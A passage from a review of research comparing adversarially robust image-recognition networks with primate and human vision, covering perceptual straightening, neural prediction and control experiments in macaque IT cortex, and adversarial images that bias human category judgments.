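| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 62.8% | −9° |
| Robust, ℓ2 budget 3 | 58.5% | −16° |
| Trained with medium noise | 23.8% | −14° |
| Trained with strong noise | 10.6% | −20° |

Results varied widely between films. For a film of a prairie, the path in the standard network was about 50° more crooked than the path in pixel space, compared with 30° more crooked in the robust network with an ℓ2 budget. But this robust network had a straighter path than the standard network for all 11 films. The straightest layers of the robust networks straightened films by an average of close to 30°, the amount measured for human perception. The layers that best predicted V1 straightened films by about 10°, similar to V1.

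Toosi and Issa also tried to recreate the middle frames of each film from its first and last frames. They took a network's activations for those two frames, interpolated linearly between them, and searched for images that would produce the interpolated activations. The images from a standard network looked like a blurry blend of the two frames, while those from a robust network looked more like the real middle frames. For a film of water, similarity to the real frames was 0.47 with the standard network and 0.76 with the robust one, where 1 means identical.

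None of the networks had been trained on films, so this counts as a successful prediction for robust training. Random noise worked too, so the result isn't specific to adversarial training. Random noise is also easier to imagine in a brain, where signals from the eye are always noisy. The network trained with strong noise straightened films the most but named only about one image in ten correctly, so a straight path doesn't require good object recognition.

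Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, studied a wider range of networks. Adversarial training gave straighter paths in both transformers and convolutional networks trained to name objects. It had little effect on networks that label every pixel, whose output has to change as things in the scene move. Networks built to withstand blur, shifts and other ordinary image corruptions did not straighten films in the same way.

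VOneNet is more robust than a standard network, and its built-in V1 stage straightens films, but the paths become crooked again in later layers. Harrington and colleagues conclude that the straightening comes from adversarial training rather than from robustness itself. They also found that simple models with hand-designed filters straightened films more than adversarial training did, so a brain could have straight paths because of its early filters, without anything like adversarial training.

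### Weaker results beyond V1

Many of these comparisons use Brain-Score, a public platform that tests networks on recordings from several visual areas and on behaviour. Toosi and Issa used it to test their networks and found that adversarial training and noise training both improved the prediction of V1, but the robust networks' scores declined along the ventral stream from V1 towards IT. Robust and standard networks predict responses in human brain scans about equally well.

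Toosi and Issa suggest that part of the decline comes from the robust networks' lower accuracy, since networks that recognize objects better have tended to predict V4 and IT responses better. Harrington and colleagues cite one success in V4, a 2022 paper by Berrios and Deza that reported the best Brain-Score for that area with an adversarially trained transformer. But the network had also learned to handle rotated images and had an unusual two-stream design, so its score may not be due to adversarial training.

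### Decision variable correlation

An encoding model's readout can select whichever features happen to match a neuron's responses. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) introduced a stricter comparison, which tests whether the images that are easy or hard for a network to classify are also easy or hard for a monkey's brain.

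Suppose the task is to tell cars from chairs. A brain or a network might represent one car as very clearly a car and another as almost a chair. The method gives each image a number, the decision variable, that expresses this. It then measures how well the numbers from two observers agree:

1. Reduce each observer's responses, whether from neurons or network units, to 25 principal components.
2. Find the direction in this space that best separates cars from chairs.
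3. Record how far along that direction each image falls. This is its decision variable.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the cars alone, then across the chairs alone.
5. Repeat for every pair of categories and average the results.

The fourth step needs to keep the categories apart because any two good classifiers separate cars from chairs. A correlation over all the images would therefore be high even if the observers agreed on nothing else.

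The fourth step also needs a correction for noise. The team splits each observer's neurons or units into two halves and gets a decision variable from each half. The correlation between these two decision variables is the observer's reliability. The team then divides the average correlation between two observers by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the correlation between observers is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the corrected value is 0.3/√0.36 = 0.5.

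Qian and colleagues applied this to recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques, with 100 neurons from each animal. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, and the recordings averaged 50 presentations of each image. The team took the networks' responses from the last layer before the output.

| Observers compared | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
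| Monkeys and 43 standard networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 robust networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to show that robust training does harm, since the standard networks varied with a standard deviation of 0.05. But there is no sign of a benefit, and both values are about half the agreement between the monkeys. When the team treated raw pixel values as an observer, the correlations with the two monkeys were 0.15 and 0.20, not far below those of the networks.

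The robust networks agreed with one another more than the two monkeys did, even though their architectures ranged from ResNets to transformers. Adversarial training evidently narrows down the features a network can use, much as the theory of robust features suggests. In these tests, however, it made the networks more alike without bringing them closer to the monkeys. Some of the agreement among the networks may come from their similar training procedures.

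These results are compatible with the better prediction of V1, because they concern later areas and measure something different. A layer can contain the information needed to predict a neuron even if the network's own decisions depend on other information. Using only the last layer may also put networks at a disadvantage, because an earlier layer might match V4 better. The monkeys' agreement with each other was 0.63 in V4 and 0.41 in IT, so no network could be expected to reach 0.57 in every area.

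### Better recognition no longer brings better prediction

For older networks, lower accuracy is a reasonable explanation for the robust networks' poor results in V4 and IT. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that Brain-Score results for IT rose with ImageNet accuracy until networks reached about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above 70%, more accurate networks predicted IT worse.

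The team found the same reversal in a second set of IT recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of networks, 111 of which recognized objects about as well as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, predicted these neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data helped to explain which of the less accurate networks predicted IT best, but no feature of design or training explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

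Qian and colleagues saw a similar trend across their 43 standard networks. The correlation between accuracy and agreement with the monkeys was −0.70, and it was −0.84 for a third monkey from another experiment. This trend makes the accuracy explanation harder to accept, because the robust networks were mostly less accurate than the standard ones but did not agree with the monkeys more.

Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of ImageNet pictures that matter for recognizing the object, then computed which pixels most affected each network's decision and compared the two sets of maps. The maps from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the human maps best, capturing about 50% of their variance, while more accurate networks matched much less well. This fits the claim that robust networks rely on parts of an image closer to those people use. But the network maps come from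 gradients, which adversarial training is known to make cleaner and more concentrated on the object, so some of the advantage could come from clearer maps rather than a different way of deciding.

### The limits of a fixed image set

Much of the evidence about IT comes from the same few recordings. The Brain-Score test cited by Linsley and colleagues and the main analysis by Qian and colleagues use the same dataset, in which monkeys saw computer-generated objects on natural backgrounds. These images may be so simple that two networks could do equally well on them while using very different features. Qian and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate the categories with about 70% accuracy from raw pixels alone, and its weights showed the outlines of cars and chairs.

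The eigenspectrum's exponent depends on the images as well as the network. When Kong and colleagues showed networks the same scenes at higher resolution, the exponents fell, because there was more fine detail to encode. The robust networks still had higher exponents than the non-robust ones at every resolution.

The larger problem is that robustness concerns small changes to an image, while the images in a fixed set are far apart. Two 224 by 224 colour photographs that differ by 0.3 at every value, on a 0-to-1 scale, are about 116 apart in ℓ2 distance. The robust ResNet-50 learned to ignore changes of up to 3. An encoding model fitted to thousands of photographs can therefore predict a neuron's response to each of them without showing how the neuron would respond to a small change in any one. A standard and a robust network could get the same score and still make opposite predictions about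 that change. An experimenter would have to show the animal the altered image to find out which prediction is right.

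## Driving neurons with images made from a model

An experimenter can test an encoding model by using it to alter photographs. A program changes a photograph so that the model predicts a chosen neuron will fire more or less, and the experimenter then checks whether it does. In inferior temporal (IT) cortex, robust networks do much better on this test than standard ones, even when both predict responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

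### Recording, fitting and testing

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one in two macaques. Their electrodes sat in face patches, parts of IT that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. The experiment had four steps:

1. On the first day, a monkey looked at natural photographs while the team recorded from its IT cortex.
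2. For each recording site, the team fitted one encoding model based on the standard network and one based on the robust network, using responses to 800 photographs. They tested both models on photographs left out of the fit.
3. They picked the five most reliable sites and ten starting photographs. For each site and each model, a program made 11 versions of every starting photograph, which should raise or lower the site's response in set steps.
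4. The next day, the monkey saw the new images, and the team compared the recorded responses with the intended ones.

Neuroscientists call this a closed loop, because the animal's responses on one day determine the images it sees on the next.

The images came from a technique called feature accentuation. It works like an attack in adversarial training, except that the program follows the gradient of a neuron's predicted response rather than of the loss, changing the pixels until the prediction reaches a target. If a photograph makes a neuron fire 40 times a second, the targets for its 11 versions might be 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 65. Some other methods rely on an image generator, which biases every picture towards looking natural. Prince and colleagues avoided generators so that the changes would come only from the encoding model.

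### Equal predictions, unequal control

At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new natural photographs almost equally well, but the images made from the two models had very different effects. For each starting photograph, the team correlated the recorded responses with the 11 intended levels. The table gives the average correlation for each monkey, with the standard deviation across the five sites in brackets.

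| | Images from the robust network | Images from the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

The intended level accounts for about 73% of the variance in the responses when the correlation is 0.855, and about 22% when it is 0.470. Noise in the recordings would lower both figures, but it can't easily explain the gap, since the images from both networks targeted the same sites.

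To raise a site's response, the robust network tended to bring out coherent face-like contours in the images, whereas the standard network changed local textures such as hair and fur. This is the team's impression from looking at the images, but it makes sense for sites in face patches.

The experiment covers only ten sites, all reliable and all in one kind of region. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a neuron's firing rose by one spike a second for every five intended, the correlation could still be perfect. The results therefore show that the robust network was better at changing the neurons' firing in the right direction and in regular steps, but not that it predicted the size of the changes.

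### Images on which the two models disagree

Prince and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that firing increased or decreased as the robust model predicted, even though the standard model predicted the opposite.

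Wang thinks the two models share the features that matter for natural photographs, and that each adds some of its own. In this interpretation, the robust model's extra features correspond to something in the brain, while the standard model's are mostly spurious. The team fitted the readout with both ridge regression, which keeps all the weights small, and lasso, which sets many of them to exactly zero. All the resulting models were about equally accurate on natural images.

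An experiment like this is efficient because at least one of the models must be wrong about each image. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte argue for the approach in a review summarized in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*. They point out that flexible models can all look consistent with ordinary data, so experimenters learn more where the models' predictions differ.

The approach isn't limited to vision. In 2026, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere used it for the auditory cortex, comparing models where their predictions differ.

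### More networks, monkeys and brain areas

The results of comparing two networks could be peculiar to that pair. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment with five macaques and ten networks. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some of them adversarially trained. The team recorded from the front part of IT, from V4, or from V3, an area between V2 and V4. For each site, they used the layer of each network that best predicted the site's responses, which makes for a fairer comparison than picking one layer in advance.

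All the networks except AlexNet predicted neurons' responses to natural images with similar accuracy, but their altered images differed a great deal. Only those from the adversarially trained ResNet and the adversarially trained transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended. At the best sites, the correlation between intended and recorded responses was above 0.8. As in the first experiment, the robust networks' images emphasized shape, while the others emphasized texture.

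A transformer showed the same advantage as a ResNet, so the benefit probably comes from adversarial training rather than from a particular architecture. The team published a longer account, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, in August 2026. In a Kempner Institute post with the same title (2026), the researchers explain that the 11 target levels went far beyond the firing rates that natural images produce. The test therefore requires a model to handle more than small changes, since it must also extrapolate to responses that were not in the data used to fit it.

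These results may be compatible with those of Qian and colleagues, who found no benefit of robust training in V4 and IT. They compared which natural-looking images were easy or hard for a network and a monkey's brain to classify. A robust network could match the brain no better than a standard one in this respect and still make fewer mistakes about images unlike any in the original set.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

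*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for three findings from the control experiments. Models that predict neurons' responses well do not always control them well. Models that fail at control tend to alter fine detail in the images, which has less effect on the neurons. Some of these models can still predict which images from other models will work.

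Their explanation starts from the linear readout w · x, where x is the list of an image's features and w is the list of fitted weights. Experimenters test the readout's predictions on natural images, whose features may hardly vary in the direction of w. But a program has to move an image's features in that direction to control a neuron.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that images vary in only two ways. Direction 1 is a coarse feature such as the outline of a face, with a variance of 1. Direction 2 is a fine texture that barely changes from one natural image to the next, with a variance of 0.0001. The neuron responds only to the outline, but the fitted model has also given a weight to the texture:

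neuron: r = 1 × x₁ + 0 × x₂

model: r̂ = 1 × x₁ + 3 × x₂

On natural images, the mistaken weight barely affects how well the model predicts responses. The texture adds only 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009 to the variance of its predictions, so the correlation between prediction and response is 1/√1.0009, or above 0.999.

Now a program uses the model to raise the neuron's response as efficiently as possible, by changing the image one unit along the fitted weights (1, 3). The weights have length √10, or about 3.16, so the step is 0.32 in outline and 0.95 in texture. The model predicts that the response will rise by 3.16, but it rises by only 0.32 because the neuron does not respond to texture. The step in texture is 95 times the standard deviation found in natural images, so almost nothing in the original data could have revealed the error.

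The table compares this step with two others.

| Change to the image (outline, texture) | Change the model predicts | Actual change in the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (0.32, 0.95), designed with the fitted model | +3.16 | +0.32 |
| (1, 0), designed with an accurate model | +1 | +1 |
| (−1, 1), designed to make the two models disagree | +2 | −1 |

The middle row shows how a model that controls neurons poorly can still correctly predict how they respond to another model's images. An accurate model changes only the outline, which the faulty model weights correctly. The last row matches the result for the controversial stimuli, where the neurons responded as the robust model predicted.

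A weight of 3 may look like an implausibly large mistake, but ordinary noise can produce it. In simple regression, when the features are uncorrelated, the typical error in a weight is about

σ / (s√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the responses, s is the standard deviation of the feature and n is the number of images. With 800 images and noise as large as the neuron's own variation (σ = 1), the error is about 0.035 for the outline and 3.5 for the texture. Wang and colleagues treat the general case with random matrix theory, a branch of mathematics about large tables of random numbers. From the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neurons, they predict which weights will have the largest errors, and so when control will fail.

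In the example, the neuron's response rises by a tenth of the predicted amount, but it rises steadily, so without noise the correlation between intended and actual responses would be perfect. If the program made 11 images with intended changes spread evenly from −1 to +1, and the recorded responses contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation would be about 0.90 with an accurate model. With the faulty one, the neuron's response would change only from −0.1 to +0.1, and the correlation would be about 0.21. A gap like the one that Prince and colleagues measured could therefore arise from weights that don't worsen predictions for natural images.

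Ridge regression would shrink the mistaken weight in this example. But in the real experiments, it penalizes large weights on a network's features, not on the pixels. A standard network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in its features, so a program can exploit even small weights.

This also suggests why adversarial training would help. Srinivas and colleagues measured lower off-surface sensitivity in robust networks, and Kong and colleagues found a smaller share of fine-stripe units, so a readout fitted to a robust network has fewer misleading features to draw on. If this is right, the robust network's advantage would come mostly from being less sensitive to things that neurons don't respond to, rather than from better capturing what they do respond to.

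Wang and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by restricting the program to changes that keep an image natural. This restriction could also help test the explanation. If a standard network then controlled neurons as well as a robust one, its features for natural images would be adequate, and the fault would lie in its response to unnatural changes.

### Steering several neurons at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) attempted the more difficult task of raising the activity of some sites in IT without changing that of neighbouring sites. Their model was a ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a budget of 2, plus a readout fitted to typically ten sites. They fitted the readout using two presentations of each of 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, many more than Prince's team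 used, and showed the altered images the next day. The main results come from six experiments in three monkeys.

The team treated the activity of the ten sites as a point in a ten-dimensional space. A goal is a direction u in that space, such as "raise site 3 and nothing else" or "raise sites 2, 5 and 9 together". If an altered image changes the activity by Δ, the intended effect is the part of Δ that lies along u:

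intended effect = Δ · u

The side effect is the length of what remains, scaled so that it doesn't grow just because there are more sites:

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

The intended effect and the side effect are both in units of a site's normal variation across natural images, so a change of four units is roughly the difference between its weakest and strongest usual responses. If the target site rises by 3 units and each of the nine others shifts by 1, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is √9/√9 = 1.

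For each photograph, a program adjusted the pixels in 5,000 small steps to maximize the predicted intended effect while keeping the predicted side effect below a limit of between 0.1 and 0.5 units. According to the model, each photograph needed a different alteration. The team looked for a single pattern that would work when added to any image, but the model predicted no net effect. It also predicted that ordinary image-enhancement tools would be largely ineffective.

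In one experiment, the team raised the activity of individual sites in a group of seven. The table gives results for three of those sites, using 50 photographs. Each electrode picked up several neurons, which is why the firing rates are so high.

| Target site | Range for unaltered photographs (spikes per second) | Average for altered photographs | Average rise in units of normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
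| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5 |

Each site's response rose strongly only when the team targeted that site, and otherwise it usually stayed close to normal. The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers.

When the goals involved combinations of sites, the average intended effect was 2.7 units, 2.6 times the side effect. Part of the side effect varied in direction from photograph to photograph, so the ratio rose to 4.9 when the team averaged the changes over many images before measuring the side effect. A later brain area that adds up signals over a second or two might therefore receive a cleaner signal than the single-image figures suggest.

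The method also worked with image sequences closer to everyday vision. The team cut smartphone photographs of 12 scenes into sequences of eight views, each shown for about 180 milliseconds to imitate eye movements. They tried to make the responses of six sites across 11 conditions form a pattern that spelled "MIT". The letters were clearly recognizable in the recordings, and the effects were about as large as in the usual laboratory set-up.

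The model usually identified which combinations of sites would be easier to drive, but it overestimated how far their responses would move and underestimated the side effects. This may be because a monkey's brain differs from the network, or because the fitted readout contains errors. To see how much the readout alone could matter, the team replaced the monkey's neural sites with units from the network itself, so that the model had exactly the right features and only the readout had to be learned. Even when the readout was fitted on a set of images as large as ImageNet, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times lower than the model predicted. This fits the regression theory, and it means that weaker control than predicted is not by itself evidence that a network has the wrong features.

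Gaziv and colleagues used only a robust network to guide these experiments, so the results do not show how well a standard network would have done. They chose it because it was already among the leading models of the ventral stream. Their success shows that a robust network can be a useful guide to IT, but the evidence that robust training itself helps comes from the direct comparisons by Prince and Wang.

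### Probing the models without a brain

Testing neurons directly requires implanted electrodes, which researchers can rarely use in people. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, instead tested how easily a small change to an image could alter the predictions of encoding models of human brain scans. Nobody viewed the altered images in a scanner, so the results can't show whether a real brain would respond as any of the models predicted.

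The scans came from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. The models predicted activity in three regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and places. McNeal and Ratan Murty used 14 pre-trained networks, along with versions of ResNet-50 that others had adversarially trained with different budgets. For each small volume of brain tissue, they searched for the image change within an ℓ2 budget that moved the predicted response furthest:

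sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | g(f(x)) − g(f(x + δ)) |

Here f is the network and g is the fitted readout. Most of the analysis used a budget of 5, and people in a pilot test did not notice changes that small.

The standard and robust models predicted the real scans about equally well, but small image changes easily disrupted the standard models' predictions. In one example, a standard model correctly predicted a high response in the face region to a photograph of a face. A barely visible change to the photograph drove the prediction to the opposite extreme, while the same change with its pixels shuffled had almost no effect. The robust models' predictions were much steadier. An encoding model therefore still has the weaknesses of its underlying network after its readout is fitted to brain data.

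This steadiness is unsurprising, because adversarial training aims to produce it. It is more informative to test whether different models are sensitive to the same changes. McNeal and Ratan Murty made small changes that strongly affected one model and applied them to the others. Changes made from standard networks had little effect on any other model. Those made from robust networks had somewhat more effect on other models, though they still affected the model they came from most. A broader comparison, using all the directions to which the 50 best volumes in a region were sensitive, also found more overlap among robust models. The most sensitive directions of standard models were nearly at right angles to one another.

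If two models both described the brain correctly, they would agree about which changes matter, so the lack of agreement counts against the standard models. The overlap among the robust models is weaker evidence that they are right. The standard networks had many different designs, but the robust ones all had the same architecture and training method and differed only in budget, so they could share the same mistakes.

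In another test, the researchers increased the allowed change to each picture until the model's prediction had shifted by a set amount. Robust networks needed much larger changes, which had recognizable content. Changes meant to raise the predicted response in the face region made parts of a picture look more like a face, and those meant to lower it weakened facial features. For the place region, people turned into parts of the background when the goal was to raise the response, and the scene was blurred or erased when the goal was to lower it. With standard networks, the pictures showed no meaningful change, even for BLIP2, the most stable of them. The changes from robust networks also transferred well to other models, and better than random noise of the same size. But any reasonable model of a face region should predict a higher response when a picture visibly gains a face, so the changes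 transferred well partly because they were visible.

The robust models' equal accuracy on ordinary scans also warrants some caution, because an earlier study, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2024), found that adversarial training made encoding models more stable but worse at predicting brain responses. The study also found that readouts with few non-zero weights tended to be more stable, so part of a model's fragility may come from the fitting method rather than the network.

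People can fail to notice an image change that still affects neurons. In Gaziv's experiments, almost invisible changes pushed sites in IT well beyond their usual range, and other researchers have used adversarial attacks to measure how fragile IT neurons are. A good model of IT should be sensitive to some small changes, because a model that ignored all of them would be wrong about the neurons Gaziv's team recorded. McNeal and Ratan Murty treat a large response to an imperceptible change as a sign that a model is unlike the brain, but this assumption needs testing.

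## How sensitive monkeys and people are to small targeted changes

The case for robust networks as models of vision assumes that primate vision is itself robust. For years, the main evidence was that people are hardly affected by random noise or by image changes designed to fool standard networks. These are easy tests to pass because they don't use any information about the brain. When researchers used robust networks to design the changes, neurons in IT were about as sensitive as the units of those networks. People were also easier to mislead than most researchers had expected.

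### Attacking neurons in IT

To find the worst small change to an image, an attacker needs the gradient of the system under attack, and no one can compute a gradient through a living brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked a model of the brain instead and improved the model as they went. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex over six days, repeating four steps:

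1. They started with a robust ResNet-50, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2, and gave it one output for each site.
2. For each site and photograph, PGD searched for the small change that would raise the predicted response most and the one that would lower it most. The team kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
3. The monkey saw the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each while the team counted spikes.
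4. The team retrained the model on the new responses and used it to design the next day's attacks.

The network's own weights also changed, unlike in an ordinary encoding model. The attacks became stronger as the model learned. With a budget of 1, they moved the sites' responses 2.7 times as far on the last day as on the second.

Spikes per second and the activity of a network unit are in different units, so the team divided each change by the site's or unit's normal variation:

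sensitivity(ε) = average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

Here r is the response and σ is its standard deviation across ordinary photographs. If σ is 40 spikes a second for a site and the attacks change its response by 20 on average, its sensitivity is 0.5.

In a standard ResNet-50, the attacks moved units by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in two robust networks, both trained with a budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The measured sensitivity of IT is a lower bound, because the attacks on the neurons relied on an imperfect model, while those on the networks used exact gradients and the best of 100 attempts. The true gap between IT and the robust networks may therefore be larger.

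The attacks also overturned the sites' preferences. Guo and colleagues found the ImageNet categories to which each site responded most and least, then altered pictures from the least preferred category. At one site, a change of 2.5 was enough for pictures of dogs to produce as strong a response as the site's most preferred category. The average change needed across 17 sites was 4.0 according to the paper's figure, but slightly over 2.5 according to its text. With a change of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes a second on average, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories, even though the pictures usually did not look like those categories.

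The sites responded even to changes of 1, which is smaller than turning a single black pixel white (1.73). When the team showed 50 people pairs of images and asked whether the two were identical, people detected changes of 1 only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Real IT neurons therefore respond to some changes that people can't see, though far less than standard networks do. This complicates McNeal and Ratan Murty's test of models.

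The match with robust networks depends partly on the choice of training budget, since a network trained with a smaller one would be more sensitive. The comparison the team used to pick its starting model is better evidence. They compared ResNet-50s trained with different budgets on how similar they were to IT, how well they predicted IT responses and how well attacks on them transferred to the neurons without any fitting. The network trained with a budget of 2 came first on all three.

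### How perception can stay stable when single neurons do not

Guo and colleagues called their result an apparent paradox because primate vision seems robust but its neurons are not. They suggested that object recognition in primates may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accepted the measurements but denied that there is a paradox. In their view, the result is surprising only if IT uses a sparse code, in which a few neurons carry the category of an object. If a neuron that normally responds most to pressure gauges fires strongly at an altered picture of a dog, and the monkey still sees a dog, then that neuron's firing can't be what makes the monkey see a pressure gauge. They also argued that robust neurons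 are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust visual system.

For example, suppose a later brain area tells dogs from cats by averaging 1,000 IT sites. Each site responds at +0.2 to a dog and −0.2 to a cat, in units of its normal variation. An attack that pushes one site 3 units towards "cat" lowers the average for a dog only from 0.2 to 0.197, so the viewer still sees a dog. Suppose instead that no small change to the image can move any site by more than 0.25. Each site is now robust, but an attack that moves all of them 0.25 towards "cat" lowers the average to −0.05, so the viewer sees a cat.

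The first half of the example resembles the steering experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, which strongly changed the responses of one chosen site but barely changed those of its recorded neighbours. To change a decision that depends on many neurons, an attacker would need a single image change that shifts most of their responses in the right direction, which should take a larger perturbation budget.

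Guo and colleagues also concluded that a neuron's preferred category is a poor guide to what it does, so the two sides disagree less than it first seems. Neither side knows whether the monkey was fooled, because it only had to keep its eyes still. Lonnqvist and colleagues assumed that it saw the pictures correctly. They called for more tests of behaviour and larger recordings.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues had tested both a population of neurons and behaviour, using much larger changes. They altered pictures of human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look human, and noise patterns to look like human faces. They recorded from face patches in two monkeys and trained a classifier to read the category from all the recorded neurons together. People recruited online sorted the same pictures.

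Changes designed to fool 14 standard networks had almost no effect on the neurons or the people, even at the largest size. Changes designed using a standard ResNet-101 fitted to 22 face-patch neurons had more effect. The neural classifier labeled the altered human faces as monkeys about 19% of the time, and people did so 64% of the time. Across individual images, the effects on neurons and on people agreed as closely as the variability in the data allowed.

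Yuan and colleagues estimated that people needed over 100 times as much change as the networks did, measured as the average squared change per pixel value. Squaring exaggerates the difference. For turning human faces into monkeys, the thresholds were 750 for people and 2.1 for networks, so people needed a change about 19 times as large in ℓ2 norm. Even 19 is probably too high, because the team could search for a network's weak points directly but had to guess at people's.

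### Small biases in human choices

The first experiments on people used networks without robust training. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed each change to fool ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to fool other systems too. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. Each colour value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

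Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. As a control, the team turned the change upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of disturbance the same but destroyed its relation to the picture. People made more mistakes when the change was upright.

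The team also tested whether the changes pushed people towards a particular answer. They altered pictures of other things, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog", and people chose the targeted category more often than chance. But the altered pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain may correct the error when there is time. Alternatively, people may have other weaknesses that networks without feedback can't reveal.

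In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used changes of 2 to 16 steps. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, for example an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 steps, people gave the answer that the networks predicted 52% of the time. The effect was reliable across 389 people, but a network not used to design the changes gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time. When people had to name the object instead, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

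When people compared changes from a transformer with changes from a convolutional network, they tended to find the transformer's more convincing, and those changes followed the edges in the picture more closely. Since changes from both kinds of network influenced people, Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that the overlap between people and networks comes from subtle statistical patterns in natural images rather than from a brain-like architecture.

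The results of experiments like these depend on which answers people can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict how networks would label many strange images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attributed much of it to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and such guesses work well when there are few possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. To show that a network shares something with human vision, an experiment therefore needs a comparison in which people have the same choices but see images designed using a different network.

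### Changing the object that people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made that comparison between standard and robust networks. They used one standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They applied PGD to each network to alter photographs in two ways. Some changes moved the network's output away from the correct category and towards any other, while others moved it towards a chosen category, such as from "dog" to "crab".

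The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern shown afterwards. They then had unlimited time to choose from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The labels changed position on every trial. The team also mixed in pictures of plain circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

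Most of the results concern ℓ2 budgets of up to 30, a range in which random changes leave people's object recognition intact. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image is clearly visible, since it shifts each colour value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. It is also ten times the budget used to train the most effective network.

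Image changes generated with the standard network had almost no effect on people. With changes of size 30 from the robust network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original object. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending the photograph with a picture from the target category, within the same size limit, did not work.

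Training with a budget of 1 made a network much less effective at misleading people, and training with a budget of 10 made it somewhat less efficient than training with 3. Networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category than those trained with an ℓ2 budget. So adversarial training does not produce the full effect with every budget.

The effect also appeared with other starting images. The network steered people to the chosen category 51% of the time with photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% with random noise. The noise result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the images were not convincing examples of their target, and noise contains no object to compete with the target. Gaziv and colleagues also steered people towards new animal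 categories, though less reliably. Changing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, which sets these images apart from those of Elsayed's team.

The table compares the studies of people on a common scale. For the ℓ2 budget and the squared changes, the size is the typical change to each colour value.

| Study | Networks that designed the changes | Size, in steps out of 255 | Effect on people |
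|---|---|---|---|
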